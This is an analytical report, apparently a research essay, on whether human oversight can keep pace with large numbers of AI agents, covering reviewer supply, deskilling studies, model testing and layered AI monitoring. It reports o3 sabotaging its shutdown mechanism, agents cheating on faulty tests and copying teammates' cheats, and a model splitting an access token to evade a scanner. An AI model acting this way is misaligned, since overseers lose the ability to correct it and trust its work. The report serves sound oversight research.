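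One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. These explanations are unconfirmed, and the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Having a person make the final decision would not settle the question. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, the model had played in the strike. Even a careful person can mistakenly approve a target if the information about it is out of date, and the approval adds very little if there is no time to check that information.

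### What raises the limit

One person can oversee more agents when each agent runs reliably for longer. If interventions still take 3 minutes, doubling the time an agent can work alone from 30 minutes to an hour raises fan-out from 11 agents to 21. The hypothetical firm with 10 reviewers and 1,000 agents running day and night has one reviewer on duty for about every 420 agents. Each agent would have to go about 30 hours between 3-minute interventions to keep those reviewers busy no more than 70% of the time.

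This works only if checking time grows more slowly than the length of the run. If a person needs one minute to check every ten minutes of an agent's work, fan-out is 11 whether the agent runs for an hour or a week, and longer runs would only mean fewer, longer reviews. Premise 3 assumes that oversight works this way, needing human time in proportion to what the agents do. If that is true, more reliable agents help only by reducing the share of their work a person has to examine.

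Better summaries can reduce the time each check takes. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes oversight as a problem of allocating limited attention. A supervisor of hundreds of agents cannot read their full histories and has to decide which ones to examine closely. Foster proposes summaries of each agent's goals, current state, recent actions and pending decisions. If a summary cut the ten minutes of reading in the earlier example to one, a person could follow about ten times as much work, but would depend on the summary to include anything that had gone wrong.

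Asking people fewer, more important questions may also help. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests for individual actions but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Part of the difference must be that people have preferences about plans and don't care about most commands, but it does show that they are still willing to say no when a question seems worth their time. An agent might not follow a plan after it is approved, so plan approval can replace only some of the later checks.

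Reid and colleagues also recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This prevents an organisation from exceeding the limit without noticing, though it doesn't raise the limit. They also suggest having people make some decisions themselves, so that reviewers stay engaged and in practice.

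Making actions reversible may save the most attention, because people can let agents make mistakes and correct them afterwards. Some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone, but Anthropic estimates that these make up only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface. At that rate, about 40,000 of the roughly 5 million decisions that agents make each week in the hypothetical firm would be irreversible. The ten reviewers could spend 36 seconds on each if they reviewed nothing else.

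The 0.8% is an AI model's estimate for individual actions, nearly half of them in software engineering, where restoring an earlier version is relatively easy. The share could be much higher in medicine or policing. Agents can also do irreversible damage through a series of steps that each look reversible. Even a reversible mistake does lasting harm if nobody notices it in time, so people still need a way to find mistakes among the millions of actions they never approved.

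## Will enough people be able to do the overseeing?

If every agent needs a skilled human reviewer, there will be far too few reviewers, and falling birth rates will be only a small part of the reason. An overseer needs the skill to judge an agent's work, the authority to stop the agent and the time to review the work. The number of people with all three can shrink even while the population grows. In the United States, young workers seem to be having more trouble getting the jobs in which people usually learn to judge such work, though it is unclear how much of this is due to AI.

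Suppose a hospital uses agents to recommend drug doses and employs 50 pharmacists. Only 20 know enough about complicated cases to spot a wrong dose, 10 of those 20 are allowed to overrule an agent, and 4 of those 10 have time to check. The hospital therefore has only 4 overseers. It could free up time for 6 more within weeks, and it could change a rule to give another 10 the authority to overrule agents. Training the other 30 could take years, so skill is harder to increase than time or authority.

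### A model of the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task: the cost of having an agent do it ($c_A$) and the cost of having a person verify the result ($c_H$). In the simplified version of their model, these are

$$c_A=\frac{i}{K}\qquad\qquad c_H=\frac{w\,t}{S}$$

Here $i$ is how hard the task is to automate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $K$ is the computing power and knowledge available to AI. In the second formula, $w$ is the wage, $t$ is how long a mistake takes to appear, and $S$ is the reviewers' accumulated experience. A programming error may appear in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years, and the reviewer is responsible for it all that time. Experience lowers the cost because experts can foresee problems without waiting for them to happen.

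A firm uses an agent if the cost of automating the task, $c_A$, is less than the wage, and verifies the result if the cost of human checking, $c_H$, is less than the most it will pay for it. More computing power eventually makes every task cheap enough to automate but doesn't change $c_H$. Agents therefore take on more and more tasks that cost more to check than firms will pay. Firms may still profit from these tasks because other people bear part of the cost when something goes wrong.

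The model's other main claim is that automation also reduces the supply of experienced reviewers. Experience changes according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=T_m+T_{sim}-\delta S$$

where $T_m$ is the share of time people spend doing routine work, $T_{sim}$ is the share they spend on deliberate practice, and $\delta$ is the rate at which experience fades. When agents take over the routine work, $T_m$ falls, and junior workers miss the practice that would have made them good reviewers. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop".

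Suppose, as a made-up example, that people in a profession build experience through routine work, which takes up half their time, and lose 5% of that experience each year. Their experience levels off at 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10 units. If agents then cut routine work to a tenth of people's time, experience falls to about 6.9 units after ten years and eventually to 2. A firm that could once afford to check tasks whose mistakes surface within ten weeks could, after those ten years, afford to check only tasks whose mistakes surface within about seven weeks, and eventually within two.

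To keep experience at 10 units, people would have to spend 40% of their time practising. Automation has freed exactly that much time, so they could keep up their skills without doing less checking. But practice produces nothing to sell, so someone has to pay for it, and each firm would rather hire experts another firm has trained.

The model depends on several assumptions, and the evidence for them varies:

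| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI keeps getting cheaper to use | Strong: the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year |
| Verification takes human time | Good for today's agents, but disputed for later ones |
| AI reduces the routine work that juniors do | Moderate: junior employment has fallen, but the cause is uncertain |
| Skills fade when people stop doing the work | Mixed |
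| Checking an agent's work does not build experience | Very little |

The last assumption, implicit in the formula, is that reviewers learn nothing from checking agents' work, so time spent checking adds nothing to $S$. This seems too pessimistic, since an editor learns from other people's drafts, and someone who reviews a thousand programs will see more kinds of mistakes than someone who writes twenty. If checking teaches even half as much as doing, the loss of experience would be much smaller than in the example.

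The simplified model also treats wages and checking budgets as fixed. If reviewers became scarce, their pay would rise, which would attract more people to the work but also make each check more expensive. Catalini and colleagues recognize this added expense in the fuller version of the model. They also warn that experts' corrections become training data, so experts help automate their own jobs.

### Are fewer people learning the work?

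The best evidence on junior jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month and ranked their occupations by how much of the work AI could do. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the most exposed 40% of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. In data to July 2025, the gap was 15%.

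Two details fit the idea of a missing training route. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly helps people do their work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of it began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

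Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in public data. In their main comparison, young people's employment in exposed industries fell about 16% relative to other industries and to older workers. In a household survey, the fall was about 12%, but only 2% when they weighted each combination of occupation, state and month equally. The same comparison shows falls of about 15% and 18% for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, long before language models could have been the cause. In those recessions, though, exposed industries also lost older workers, while this time the number of older workers seems to have risen slightly.

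Studies that observe which firms adopt AI have also had mixed results. Meng and Chen cite one that found slower junior hiring at adopting firms, one from Denmark that found no such decline, and one that linked an AI coding assistant to more entry-level hiring of software engineers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also reviews studies with mixed results, including one that found that UK firms with high exposure to AI had slowed hiring, particularly for junior positions.

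Managers' plans suggest that the kind of work matters more than the job title. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. A random half read that the tasks were standardised, and the other half read that the tasks required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and rated human oversight as more important, but only by 0.15 points.

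The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for juniors than for experienced workers. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people to supervise AI. Firms may not act on the managers' stated expectations, but those expectations give little sign that employers are preparing to hire many more overseers.

Even if AI explains the whole gap, the supply of experts would shrink slowly. In a profession with 40-year careers, ten years of entering classes 19% smaller than usual would shrink the workforce by about 5%. If the number of agents grew 4.6-fold a year, as the capacity to run them recently has, that growth would change the ratio of overseers to agents by as much in 12 days. The loss of junior jobs therefore matters mainly for the quality of oversight in the 2040s, when the people not hired today would have been senior.

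### Enrolment in computing

Fewer students are also choosing computing. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), enrolment in computer and information science fell 12.4% at four-year US colleges in autumn 2026, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes. Total enrolment barely changed (up 0.2%), so students are mostly choosing other subjects rather than avoiding college. The figures are preliminary and come from a panel of institutions; final figures are due in January.

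First-time, full-time enrolment in US graduate programmes in science, engineering and health also fell, by about 10% from 2024 to 2025, according to National Science Foundation survey results reported in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026). Total enrolment fell less, from 818,100 to 796,300. The number of master's students fell by about 25,000, more than the total did, so the number of doctoral students seems to have risen slightly. This is somewhat reassuring for AI research, which depends heavily on people with doctorates.

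None of these numbers measures the supply of overseers directly. Someone who checks an agent's medical advice needs to know medicine, and enrolment in health subjects rose 6.2% at four-year colleges. The fall in computing enrolment matters most for work that needs technical knowledge of AI, such as testing models and investigating failures. Most students starting in 2026 would graduate around 2030, so there would be fewer new computing graduates at a time when the number of agents could be very large.

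### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats this result as a signal that needs confirmation, because the study was a before-and-after comparison with no control group.

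The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the published criticisms. Patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection. Only 19 doctors took part, and the study did not report how long they spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become less skilled.

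A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

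| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures when they did worse without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors.

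Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of cause, but they cover minutes instead of months. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then took it away without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI got 57% right, compared with 74% for those who worked alone. This first comparison was probably unfair, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few practice problems, and AI helped weaker people pass that test.

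A second experiment with 667 people used an unaided pretest instead and found a smaller gap. People given the AI got 71% right, compared with 77% for those without it. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers, who got 65% right. Those who had asked for hints got 76%, about the same as the people without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not explain the difference. They also had no reward for correct answers, and may have cared less about fractions than an expert cares about a patient.

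*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked for AI help also did worse once the help was gone. Together, the experiments are decent evidence that letting AI supply the answers interferes with learning, but they show almost nothing about whether an expert with twenty years of experience loses the ability to recognize a mistake.

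In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in her 1983 paper on the "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

They add that poor oversight could make agents harder to oversee. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training will favour plans that are easy to approve over correct ones. Among other remedies, they propose that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's, and that they regularly do the job without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, compares working without AI to requiring pilots to fly without the autopilot.

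One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that following an agent through a long plan is much harder than judging a search result, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Their reply is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. A company could test the claim by comparing reviewers who do some of the work themselves with reviewers who only check the agents' work.

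### How many specialists are there?

Government AI institutes, AI regulators and AI safety research groups probably employ thousands of specialists worldwide. The number depends on whether it includes company staff who test models, officials who write rules and researchers who work on safety part of the time. The table uses a deliberately generous guess of 10,000 full-time specialists and compares it with Epoch AI's estimates of how many agents the world's chips could run at the end of 2027.

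| Concurrent agents | Agents per specialist | Specialist attention per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 3,300 | 0.26 seconds |
| 171 million | 17,100 | 0.05 seconds |
| 1.9 billion | 190,000 | 0.005 seconds |

Even if the guess is ten times too low, the most favourable case is only 2.6 seconds. These specialists therefore can't watch individual agents, and few of them try. They test models before release, study how models fail and write rules for the companies that use them. This work doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

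Most day-to-day overseers will have to come from the professions whose work the agents do. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers and, on the low estimate, could have 24 million frontier agents by the end of 2027. If one person could oversee ten agents, near the top of the range in experiments with robots and drones, and the agents ran day and night, the country would need about 10 million full-time overseers. That is a tenth of its knowledge workers, which is a lot but not impossible. If there were instead 1.4 billion agents running an efficient model, the country would need almost 600 million overseers, more than its whole population.

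Governments also have to compete with AI companies for technical staff. *The oversight paradox* notes that the EU's AI Office must draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. An engineer who moves from a company to a regulator does not add to the number of skilled people, but the move can improve oversight because the engineer gains the authority to demand changes.

### Can training or longer careers fill the gap?

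AI might train overseers faster than universities and junior jobs do. Catalini and colleagues propose simulations in which people could practise on rare and difficult cases without waiting for them to come up at work. In their model, such practice can fully replace routine work as a source of experience, but only if the simulation is realistic enough. They do not claim that this has already worked.

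The evidence on AI tutoring suggests that its design matters a lot. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A version designed to guide students partly prevented the harm. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but showed no clear improvement afterwards. So AI help with a job doesn't automatically teach the job. None of these studies tested whether an AI tutor can produce a competent overseer sooner.

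General courses about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. In another trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently often failed to recognize when the model was right, and an overseer has to recognize right answers as well as wrong ones.

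Workers who lose their jobs to AI could retrain as overseers, and they would already know the work. There may be few such workers so far, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Firms have mostly adjusted by not hiring beginners, who lack that knowledge. Rost and Stephany cite research in which workers with broader skills were more likely to move into occupations less exposed to automation, but this doesn't show that they can learn to supervise agents.

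Experienced people do seem to be looking for work. According to figures from the job site Indeed, quoted in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), 30% of applications for entry-level jobs in May 2026 came from people with at least ten years' experience. Employers could train some of them to oversee agents. But if employers hire these people for the entry-level jobs instead, even fewer beginners will get a first job.

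Keeping older experts at work would help soonest, because they already have the skills. If people in a profession with 40-year careers worked five years longer, its membership would eventually be 12.5% larger, enough to make up for about 26 years of entering classes that are 19% smaller than usual. In the ADP data, employment of people over 50 has grown since 2022, so employers are not pushing them out in large numbers. But this doesn't show that many would postpone retirement to check an agent's work. Those who did would need regular practice if their skills fade as assumed in the model.

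## Does every copy of an AI model need its own check?

Some checks need to happen only once per model, because all copies of a model share the same weights. Testers who find a fault in one copy have usually found it in all of them. But copies behave differently depending on their instructions, their history and the other agents around them, so overseers still need to check some of what the copies do.

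### Counting models instead of agents

A hospital that hires a thousand nurses has to check each one because they learned the job separately, but a thousand copies of an AI model have the same weights. If testers ask one copy the same question many times and 2% of its answers recommend a fatal dose, every other copy in the same set-up will recommend a fatal dose about as often when asked that question. On this view, the work of oversight grows with the number of distinct models, and premise 3, that oversight needs human time in proportion to what the agents do, is wrong.

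There are far fewer models than agents. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models that take more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, about five times what GPT-4 took. Its central projection is 10 models by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030, with a range for 2030 from 61 (conservative) to 528 (aggressive). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* expects 103 to 306 models above $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2028. The EU's AI Act uses this lower threshold to identify models that pose systemic risks.

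If 80 models power the 33 to 171 million frontier agents that the world's chips could run at the end of 2027, each model will power 0.4 to 2.1 million agents on average. With 10,000 specialists, a generous guess, there would be thousands of agents per specialist but 125 specialists per model. The number of models also grows more slowly, by about 1.7-fold a year from 2028 to 2030 in Epoch AI's projection, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year.

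These projections leave out many variants. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Further training can change a model's behaviour greatly, so testers may have to examine each variant. With ten variants per model, there would be 800 to examine and 12 or 13 specialists for each. But the most thorough tests may be necessary only for the most powerful new models. The central projection has 11 models in 2030 trained with more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run.

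### The same weights with different instructions

Agents that run the same model differ only in their context and the software around them, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Those differences can greatly affect behavior. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the researchers told it to "allow the machine to be shut down" instead of "allow yourself to be shut down". A tester who tried only one wording would have had a poor idea of how copies given the other would behave.

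The harm a fault can cause depends on the tools a copy has. A copy that misunderstands a request about a hospital's records might give a wrong answer if it can only read them, but it might delete a patient's listed allergies if it can also edit them.

An agent with a long memory also becomes less like the copy that testers examined. Arbel and colleagues compare such an agent to the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace it plank by plank. Over several months the agent may receive new weights, instructions and memories, with no obvious point at which it becomes a different agent or an old test result stops applying to it. A firm could avoid part of this problem by starting fresh sessions often, but it would lose any useful knowledge the agents had built up.

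Arbel and colleagues propose that the law count AI agents by their goals instead of their weights. Two copies of one model with opposing goals would count as two agents, while models from different companies working towards one goal might count as a single agent. They want legal penalties to work as a deterrent, and penalising one copy achieves little if another carries on with the same plan. Both goals and weights matter for oversight, because a fault can come from either.

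### Failures too rare to appear in testing

Tests can miss rare faults even when copies have identical instructions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

Suppose a model makes a harmful mistake once in 10 million actions. A test of 10,000 actions has only a 0.1% chance of revealing it. If 100 million agents each take 1,000 actions a day, they take 100 billion actions and make 10,000 harmful mistakes a day, or about one every 9 seconds. To have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake even once, testers would need to run about 30 million actions, as many as the agents take in 26 seconds.

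Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast some of these failures from small tests. Instead of recording only whether a query produced a harmful answer, they estimate the probability that it would. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones grow predictably with the number of queries. If $Q(n)$ is the probability for roughly the worst query in $n$, then

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

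where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a $10^{-6}$ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula implies it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore produce a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

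Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method is useful because developers can apply it once per model, before release. But it works only for harms they have thought to look for, and only if real queries resemble the test queries. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while going from 1,000 test queries to 100 billion actions a day would be a 100-million-fold increase.

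Shared weights do make rare faults easier to correct, because investigators who traced a few of the 10,000 daily mistakes to one cause could fix it in every copy at once. Until then, someone would have to find the mistakes and help the people they harmed. If each case took an hour, handling one day's mistakes would take 1,250 people a full eight-hour day.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

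An average failure rate doesn't show when failures will happen. If copies of a model take 100 billion actions a day, one mistake in 10 million actions could mean 10,000 mistakes every day, or none for most of the year and 3.65 million on the day an unusual input reaches every copy. The second pattern is called correlated failure, and large groups of people are less prone to it because their training and experience differ.

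Suppose 1,000 loan officers each wrongly reject 1% of applicants. They will often misjudge different people, so someone turned down at one bank has a good chance at the next. A thousand copies of one model could make as many mistakes but wrongly reject the same 1% of people everywhere.

Anthropic describes agents as "low variance", meaning they often act alike where people would act differently. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity, and they flooded it by checking the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests. One agent checking that often might do no harm, so a test of one agent could easily miss the problem.

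The agents in these experiments ran on the same model and had very similar contexts. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in practice, though still less than people do. Agents serving different customers of one coding product would be fairly close to the experimental conditions, since they share a model and surrounding software.

An organisation could reduce correlated failure by using several models, but it would then have more models to examine. The benefit might also be smaller than it seems, because companies often train models on similar data with similar methods, so different models could share the same faults.

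### Agents that learn to cheat from each other

Some failures appear only when agents interact. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Each copy treated interference from the others as deliberate. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work. None of the three instructions was harmful by itself, so a person checking them separately would have found nothing wrong. The outcome also depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

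The most detailed evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). After preregistering the design and predictions, Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified, and forbade them to tamper with the tests or write code to fit particular test inputs. An agent counted as cheating if it broke either prohibition to pass the faulty test, for example by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer it required.

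In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check usually labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty test. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' work, all of it honest | 4% |
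| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| Neighbours' work in a network of 256, with no cheating | 2% |
| Neighbours' work in a network of 256, with at least one cheat | 44% |

Cheating could also start without an example. In the first round of one experiment, when the shared record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests was accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and were not given it.

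For the network experiment, Vaid built 12 networks in which each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code, and planted one agent in each network that always cheated. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Where they posted warnings, it was 12% by the end. The gap between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence of copying than the team results, because Vaid controlled only where the first cheater was, not which agents later had cheating neighbours. Cheating also did not always spread, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved to a second problem.

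These results show that checking agents one at a time can underestimate how often they cheat in a team. A tester who examined this model alone would expect about 7% of agents to cheat, but the rate could be 13 times higher in a team whose record contained an accepted cheat. Rejecting bad work doesn't solve the problem if other agents can still read it. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the reviewed cheats went on to cheat.

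Early intervention worked much better than late correction. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record had labelled it accepted. Adding a note that an audit had overturned the acceptance helped somewhat, cutting cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

The results also support part of the case for testing models instead of copies. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Copying cheats therefore depends partly on the model, and developers can test for this tendency before release if they test teams as well as single agents. Testing one team arrangement may not be enough, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All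 of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with an impossible test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary work.

### Which checks grow with the number of agents

Many checks apply to a deployment, which is a model that an organisation has set up with particular instructions, tools and data. One deployment may run as a single copy or as thousands.

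| Oversight task | What the work grows with |
|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities and common faults | Distinct models and their variants |
| Testing how a model behaves in teams | Models and the main ways of arranging teams |
| Checking instructions, tools and permissions | Deployments |
| Recording who is responsible for an agent | Deployments |
| Checking shared records and agents' effects on each other | Interactions between agents |
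| Finding individual mistakes and repairing the harm | What the agents do |

The number of interactions depends on how an organisation connects its agents. If all 256 agents in a network can read each other's work, they form 32,640 connected pairs, and doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If each agent has only six neighbours, as in Vaid's networks, they form 768 connected pairs, and doubling the number of agents doubles the number of pairs. A single shared record gives overseers one place to look, but it gets longer as more agents write to it.

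Suppose the hypothetical firm's 1,000 agents belong to 20 deployments of 50 copies each, and checking a deployment takes one of its 10 reviewers a day each week. These checks use 160 of the reviewers' 400 weekly hours. That leaves 240 hours for interactions and individual mistakes, or about 5 seconds for each hour that an agent runs. If the firm doubles the number of copies in each deployment, the checks still take 160 hours, but the time left for everything else falls to 2.6 seconds per agent-hour. Premise 3 is therefore wrong about checking deployments, but it could still be right about reviewing interactions and individual mistakes.

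## How much of the overseeing can AI systems do?

AI systems can do nearly all of the reading in oversight. With good enough AI monitors, a few thousand people could review the doubtful cases from 100 million agents. But hiring more reviewers doesn't help with the cases the monitors miss, because those never reach a reviewer. Mathematicians now rely on software to check proofs too long for anyone to read, but no such software exists for most of the work agents do.

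### Layered review

In layered review, a cheap AI monitor reads every action agents take and flags the suspicious ones. A stronger, more expensive monitor examines the flagged actions, and people see only the cases that are still doubtful.

Suppose 100 million agents each make 60 decisions an hour, day and night, for a total of 144 billion decisions a day. If the first monitor flags one in 1,000, the second has 144 million to examine. If the second passes on one in 1,000 of those, 144,000 cases reach people each day, or one in a million decisions. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes 12,000 hours, which is an eight-hour day for 1,500 reviewers.

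| Escalation rate | Cases a day | Reviewers on eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 144 million | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14.4 million | 150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.44 million | 15,000 |
| 1 in a million | 144,000 | 1,500 |

Covering seven days a week with people who work five takes 40% more staff, so an escalation rate of one in 10,000 would require 210,000 full-time reviewers. If each person watched ten agents directly instead, overseeing the same 100 million agents would take 42 million people.

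The escalation rate can also change much faster than a population. A company could cut escalations by 90% in an afternoon by changing a threshold, though its monitors would then let through more of the harmful actions.

Monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise run agents, but it may not need much. If the first monitor checked every decision using 2% as much computing power as the agent, and the second used ten times as much as the agent but checked only one decision in 1,000, the two together would add 3% to the computing power needed.

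### What the monitors miss

Suppose one decision in 10 million is seriously harmful, or 14,400 a day. The first monitor catches 95% of these and misses 720. The second monitor reviews the 13,680 that the first caught, passes 95% of them on to people and wrongly clears 684. People recognise 90% of the roughly 13,000 that reach them and miss about 1,300. In total, about 2,700 harmful decisions get through each day, nearly a fifth of all the harmful ones.

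More or better reviewers could reduce only the 1,300 harmful decisions that reviewers see but miss. Reviewers might also catch far fewer than 90% of the harmful decisions they see. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, about 12,600 of the 14,400 harmful decisions would get through.

Lowering the monitors' threshold for escalation would catch some of the 1,400 cases that never reach a person, but it would also produce more false alarms. If halving those misses required ten times as many escalations, the company would need 15,000 reviewers a day instead of 1,500. The actual increase depends on the monitors and can't be calculated from these figures.

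A second layer saves human time, but it can't catch anything that the first layer missed. To catch those decisions, the company needs another monitor that also reads everything. If two first-layer monitors each caught 95% of harmful decisions and their mistakes were unrelated, 36 harmful decisions a day would get past both, compared with 720 for one monitor alone. The improvement would be much smaller if the two ran on similar models that tended to miss the same decisions.

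Rare harms are also harder for the reviewers to catch. In the example, about one in 11 escalated cases is harmful. If harmful decisions were 100 times rarer and the monitors still escalated as many cases, only about one in 1,100 would be harmful. A reviewer who handles 96 cases a day would then see a harmful one roughly every two weeks, and by then might well be clearing cases without much thought.

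The example also treats each decision separately, but some harm is visible only across a whole session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that grants access to a system. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token.

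A monitor therefore has to read an agent's session as a whole, which could mean much more reading. An agent that makes 60 decisions an hour makes 1,440 a day. A monitor that reread the whole session after every decision would read about 720 times as much as one that read each decision once. Rereading the session once an hour would take 12.5 times as much reading. A monitor that kept notes on the earlier part of the session would read even less, but it could miss something that later turned out to matter if its notes left it out.

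### Judging work that is too hard to check alone

Layered review assumes that someone can recognise a harmful action, but a reviewer who gets a thousand lines of unfamiliar code may not be able to tell whether the code is safe. Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people supervise AI systems that outnumber them or are more capable than they are. Most of its main methods date from 2018.

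Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the first of them in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It works roughly as follows:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question and argue for opposite answers.
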